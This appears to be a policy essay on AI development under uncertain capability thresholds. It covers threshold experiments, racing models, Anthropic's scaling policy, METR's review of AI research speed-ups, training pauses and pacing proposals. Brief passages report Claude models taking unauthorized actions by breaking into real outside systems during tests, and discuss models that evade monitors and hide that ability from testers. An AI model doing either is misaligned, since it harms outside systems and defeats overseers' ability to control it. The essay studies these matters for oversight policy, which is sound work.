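w ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150. With a range from 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of safety. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened.

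Experiments rarely confirm a theory this sharply, but this one is less independent of the first than it seems. Its figures for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures, so both papers probably report the same games for those two versions.

### A warning halfway through

Real negotiators meet more than once and may learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended below the threshold, the players lost 90% of the money they had kept.

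The threshold was $120 for some groups and a random amount between $0 and $240 for the others. In round 6, the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed the range for some of the groups with a random threshold, to either $84–156 or $108–132. On average, the chance of avoiding the loss was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an uncertain one. It was 38% for groups given the wider new range and 61% for those given the narrower one.

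Uncertainty did less damage here than in the single-round games. Groups that never learned the threshold still contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 for those that knew it. Much of the drop from 90% to 42% comes from the width of the range, since even $119 would have given the groups that never learned the threshold only a 50% chance of reaching it. The improvement after the precise warning could be due to luck, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Eight of the ten groups that received this warning still took an avoidable risk, since contributing $132, or $22 a player, would have made them completely safe.

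### Would AI developers behave the same way?

Mengesha applies these experiments to AI developers and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg found that only uncertainty about the location had this effect. The difference matters for AI because people disagree strongly about how bad a catastrophe would be. The experiments suggest that developers could cooperate despite that disagreement if they agreed on where the threshold was.

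Developers are worse off than the students in one way, because the students knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier experiments had all told players the probability distribution. An earlier version of that study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, reports that uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know the distribution. It also reports that early signs of others' willingness to contribute helped.

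Developers may be better off in another way, because they have more to lose. The tolerable range in the 2014 experiment grows in proportion to the loss. If each student had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the tolerable range would have been about 105 chips wide, enough to cover the range from 100 to 200. Nobody has tested this with real players, but it means the experiments show only that an uncertain threshold defeats cooperation when the penalty is modest compared with the cost of holding back.

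A recent economic model comes to a similar conclusion by another route. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Three numbers determine what happens:

- α, how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits;
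- β, how strongly its rival's progress lowers them;
- g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger from racing as a single rate of disaster. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing flat out is no longer worthwhile, even against a rival that does so, and the firms can settle into keeping pace with safety. In between, they may do either. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but each will race if it expects the other to.

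Self-interest can therefore restrain rivals if the danger is great enough, but the model assumes that both firms know the safety threshold and the risk. A firm that believed the rate was 0.4 would race even if the true rate were 1.2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries instead of firms and also finds that the outcome depends on the risk they perceive and the advantage they expect from winning.

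Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new system until they release it. With g = 0.5 and a six-month delay before its rival can respond, a firm that secretly breaks an agreement gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. Outside evaluators who report on internal systems would shorten the delay.

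An experiment with people in a race is less encouraging. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which the players knew. Players chose the unsafe option as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed.

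In this race, a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, and getting ahead brought a reward. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, all the players suffered together and none could win. AI developers face elements of both situations. A pandemic that began with one company's model would harm them all, but until then the company with the best model would have the most customers. Knowing exactly where the threshold lies would therefore probably do less to help developers cooperate than it did for the students.

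Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries set penalties themselves instead of relying on the threat of natural disaster. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. In their game, a law that fined every player €15 whenever the pot held fewer than 150 chips would give players the same incentives as a known threshold, wherever the real threshold was. Similarly, an AI regulator could withdraw a developer's licence at a stated test score. The score might be set at the wrong level, and someone would have to check it, but every developer would know what its rivals had to do.

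### Tripwires or judgement?

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue against treating thresholds as tripwires that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations, saturated tests meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these. They give three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

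The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because no government had promised to act when AI passed an examination. It shows that milestones don't change policy by themselves, which is a reason to attach commitments to them. The three reasons are stronger than the history. If a legislature had ordered in 2020 that emergency controls begin once AI matched experts on MMLU, it would have had to impose them around 2023, on systems that could not reliably finish an hour's work alone. Sarma and colleagues also see a role for triggers that prompt a *reassessment*, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

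Defenders of if-then commitments accept much of the criticism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block action. They also acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing and that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. They still support if-then commitments because these settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. Without them, Mengesha argues, officials and companies will hold the critical conversations for the first time during the crisis, or without knowing how the others are reasoning.

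Mengesha proposes a public register of such plans. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The register would let each company see what its rivals had promised, and the bond would make a promise more expensive to break than the students' pledges were, but neither would locate a threshold. Companies have a reason to resist, since vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators.

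The two sides disagree most about expensive responses. It makes sense to let a test score switch on a filter automatically, because a false alarm does little damage and the company can switch the filter off again. A mistaken halt to training is expensive, and the evidence for a halt will probably be disputed, so the company could commit to making a decision rather than to halting. If a model reached the stated score, the company's board would have to decide within 14 days whether to continue, and publish its reasons. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed might accept this, since almost all of them favoured transparency even though they could not agree on red lines.

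## What happened when AI developers neared thresholds they could not measure well?

### Biological weapons in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than its earlier models had. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out.

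Two months later OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this threshold, but it switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

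Developers could measure what their models knew about biology, but not how much that knowledge would help an attacker. In February 2026 Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

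Anthropic could act on a suspicion because the safeguards were a fairly small burden. The main ones were *classifiers*, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic says they burdened its operations only to a reasonable degree.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the filters off in conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap it disclosed in August 2026. The gap probably did little harm, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them. But the company took eleven months to find it, although checking whether a filter is running is far easier than measuring how much a model could help a terrorist.

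### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the new version weakened this commitment.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but because it was uncertain about its own results, it had "a weak external case" for joint action. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that nobody can currently stop a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers.

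The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Any duty to delay now applies only if Anthropic leads its rivals. In that case, it should hold back development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. A two-month lead would therefore require a delay of about two months at most.

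Anthropic now relies heavily on *risk reports* instead of fixed sets of safeguards for each level. It publishes these reports every three to six months to describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report with little or nothing blacked out. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

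There is a reasonable defence of all this. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it says it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An unconditional promise to pause also gives staff a motive to interpret ambiguous test results as showing that a model is still some way from the threshold. If less careful companies carry on, one developer's pause may do little for safety.

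Yet ambiguity is a poor reason for dropping a promise to pause, since Anthropic acted on an ambiguous result in biology. Acting would require a greater sacrifice at higher levels, and Anthropic loosened the commitment before it had to make that sacrifice. Its rivals may now expect other pledges to loosen when they become hard to keep. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games had the same problem with pledges that could be broken without penalty.

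In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits to having been wrong to doubt Anthropic's risk reports, because the August 2026 edition disclosed a great deal that the company could have withheld, some of it alarming. That praise assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst without saying so. An outside organisation was able to compare the public and private versions of one chapter, on AI research.

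### A threshold for AI research

Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold for AI research at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

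In May, METR (2026) published a review that agreed with the conclusion but not the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

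METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automated all of it. The wording that took effect in July 2026 covers that possibility. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
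- the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A rate of progress is easier to track than the abilities of a hypothetical junior researcher, but someone still has to choose an index to measure it, choose a period to compare it with, and work out how much of the change AI caused.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI was making its research significantly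 faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

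METR was right about that. Suppose the 1.97 estimate has a standard error of 0.2, which is optimistic for this kind of measurement, and that errors in either direction are equally likely. Then there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but the chance would still be higher than a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed.

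In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But the public got this warning 16 weeks after 15 July. In that time, a company progressing twice as fast as before would make as much progress as it used to make in about 32 weeks.

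### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was advancing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October. It conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models.

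The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
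| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, and METR found that most of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed on the overall judgement.

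Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that it had. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, a date that an outsider watching product launches would not know.

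METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows that this figure and a doubling of progress could both be roughly right, even though they seem hard to reconcile.

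Growth in effective compute comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

1 + 1 = 2, and 1 + 3 = 4

Cotra then assumes, as a simple model, that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Tripling progress with the same computing power would take 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas.

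The same assumptions suggest that a threshold at twice the overall pace may be rather late. When overall progress reaches 1.5 times its old pace, algorithms are already improving twice as fast, which takes four times the labour. If safeguards fail when the AI does more work than people can review, they could fail well before the overall pace doubles.

### Had Anthropic crossed?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines, though "about twice as fast" is naturally read as Cotra read it. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose, hypothetically, that the index rose 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and now rises 19. If it once rose 12 points a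 year for a sustained period without much help from AI, the speed-up under the policy would be only 19/12, or about 1.6. METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of METR's best evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he also argued that publishing the details would give away commercial secrets and might help rivals speed up. This is a serious argument for a company worried about a race, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

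In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the same securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Little new data can have arrived in a week, so Anthropic had probably changed its judgement.

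The filing and Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents the company publishes with new models, can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Mowshowitz quotes speed-up estimates from two of that autumn's cards, one of at least 1.5 and one of about 1.7. On those figures, Anthropic had not observed a doubling in the pace of research, but the threshold also counts an expected doubling. A company that measures a speed-up of 1.7 today and expects 2.2 by the spring has therefore met the threshold, even though its newest model has not doubled the pace of research.

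Counting expectations is sensible because it gives the company time to prepare, which makes the threshold work more like a trigger. But no one can check an expectation without a date, and the wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, does not specify how soon AI has to double the pace of research. Most people in the field expect that to happen at some point, so if any date counted, Anthropic would have met the threshold years ago.

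### A delay in training

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was holding back its next model. News outlets described this in different ways. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the "general release" of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training, although its headline also refers to a release.

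*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph about the delay, which concerns *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January. During such a delay the new model does not yet exist, though staff can go on using the models they have. If a company instead pauses only the release, it keeps the finished model from customers but can still use it for research.

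Amodei said the main reasons for the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of both before training its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

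Nolan reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It will also try waiting 14 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei wants legislators to adopt a similar rule with a longer wait.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By METR's measure, the time horizon of the best public models has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a rival that kept going could gain noticeably. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, still rose 15.9% that day. One day's rise is weak evidence against the idea that slowing down will always lower a company's share price.

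In his paragraph, Amodei doesn't link the delay to the threshold that Anthropic had declared met 20 days earlier, and the company was under other pressures. Nolan mentions that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

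An earlier slowdown had a clearer cause, since it followed cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers that isolate models during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before it could finish. OpenAI paused some training after an incident of its own. Fortune (2026) notes that some people in the industry credited both pauses to an open letter in which AI company employees had called for ways to slow development, but nobody seems to have credited a capability threshold.

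### Google DeepMind's account

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, which has its own threshold for AI research, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

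About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded less sceptical. He said in an interview that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two accounts may differ because Google DeepMind changed its mind or because its newest models changed the situation, but they can also both be true. If good ideas become harder to find, progress slows unless something compensates. AI could supply a large part of the research effort and still only keep progress at its old rate. A company in that position would depend heavily on AI without coming near a threshold set at twice the old pace.

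AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, yet one reported steady progress and the other a speed-up. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much it accelerates research. No one can tell how much of the contrast is real, because each company uses its own index. Google DeepMind also made its October finding itself, and no outside assessment like METR's has been published to compare with it.

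### Did the thresholds prompt anything?

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they turned on safeguards because they had not settled whether their models had crossed a threshold for biological risk. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better safeguards. The burden was modest, and neither company had to wait for its rivals before acting.

The threshold for AI research had a less visible effect. It gave METR something specific to check, and it led Anthropic to make a public statement that it might otherwise have avoided. But investors can sue a company for hiding risks from them, so the securities filing may have prompted that statement as much as the safety policy did. It is unknown whether the threshold also contributed to the training delay. Anthropic could answer that by stating, for each measure it takes, whether the policy required it.

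Without METR's access, the public would have had only "not yet by a factor of 2", but that access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone read the full evidence without the company's permission.

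Anthropic's next decision, in January, is whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin pretraining. In the summer, its reassigned teams had to meet criteria before they could return to their old work. If Anthropic published the criteria for the January decision beforehand, outsiders could at least check whether it had kept to them.

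## What can planners rely on when no threshold can be trusted?

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, but the public still cannot check most of the evidence. Governments will have to make many decisions on evidence no better than this. Some people want to limit the pace of development, whatever the models can do. Others would base each policy on its own kind of evidence, strengthen society's defences, or have developers advance together in agreed stages.

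### Limiting the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei. A day later there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

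Lead time matters because, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) argues, pacing AI development will require companies and governments to cooperate, and it will be too late to lay the groundwork once they need to cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in its title. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

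Amodei soon went further, arguing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the whole frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

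Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because staff can go on using the old model. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the company gets through as much work as the new model would have allowed in w/k days. As long as it doesn't finish the next model during the wait, that model is late by

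delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

If *k* is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays developers by 20 days, a 90-day wait by 30, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by less than 5. If *k* is 3, the 60-day wait delays them by 40 days. The best argument for a pace rule is therefore that it slows developers most when AI is speeding up research most, without anyone having to measure *k*.

Critics of Amodei's plan mostly think it is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only 28 if k is 1.5. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter, so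 Lifland concludes that the United States probably can't do it alone.

### How much stronger is "much stronger"?

The wait applies only to some models, so the law needs a test for which ones. Anthropic's voluntary version covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". That could include a model that is only slightly better, and the frontier could be the company's own or the world's. If it is the world's, a company that stays just behind the leader never has to wait.

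The obvious measure is a capability index like the one METR used at Anthropic. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test.

On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 3 points above its predecessor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 points above Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 points above o1, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6. If "much stronger" meant a gain of 5 points, all but Claude 3.6 Sonnet would have had to wait, whereas none would have if it meant 10. A company could also avoid a 5-point limit by splitting an 8-point gain between two models, unless the law measured the gain from the last model that completed a wait.

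No one knows whether 5 points or 10 is closer to the danger, and a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where each degree Celsius is the same increase. AI capability has no such unit. Even the recent trend depends on where analysts divide the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on Anthropic's index became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6.

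Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its *loss* over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and its *perplexity* is e^L. A model that always gives the right answer a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

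*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses to make this point.

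| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. This mismatch between the measure and capability lasted for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

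Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

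Kaplan would keep the loss figures and add three measures:

- the model's overall capability after all its training, for example on the index;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Auditors inside the companies would check the results, and the measures could determine which models have to wait under Amodei's rule.

The new measures describe the danger better than any single number, but they are harder to use. A model that is good at evading monitors may be able to hide that skill from testers. METR's assessment of the research speed-up at Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than a 60-day wait, and METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Permanent auditors would be quicker because they wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. They would still need a figure for each measure that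 triggers the wait, and Kaplan's measures alone don't provide one.

Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit on loss despite its faults if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve a common standard once they had one. They worry more that developers would keep finding better algorithms that went unused while the limit held, so a company that broke the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

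### Counting computers instead of scoring models

A pace rule doesn't have to use capability scores. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In its example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company would log every computing job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat on a basic version of this system, but that extra measures would keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 20% to make AI more capable might be using 26%.

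A limit set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the company grows. If the total triples, 20% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, almost as much as the company used before the limit. The law would have to restrict the absolute amount as well.

It is now difficult to judge which work counts as capability research. Training a model to find software flaws, for example, could serve a security product or the next frontier model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. Their definition still allows for safety research and for serving outside customers. Officials could at least check it against existing records, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*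 already includes a breakdown of the company's computing use.

### Who gains from a speed limit?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei had anticipated this charge in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation despite such accusations and had tried to put prudence ahead of profit.

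A chief executive's account of the company's motives can't settle the matter, but the design of each rule offers some evidence. Delaying models that advance the frontier hurts the leading companies most and doesn't affect a company that is catching up, so Amodei has the stronger argument on this part of the plan. Audits and resident evaluators are different, because much of their cost is the same for any company. A hypothetical bill of $20 million a year would hardly matter to Anthropic but could close a small developer. Legislators could address the objection by having the largest companies pay for the evaluators, or by exempting companies well behind the frontier.

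### Different evidence for different policies

Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on capability and labour policy on observed effects, rather than use one measure for everything. On security, they would ask in particular whether a new ability changes an existing balance, such as the one between hackers and network defenders. Investment in research would continue regardless of what anyone believed about timelines.

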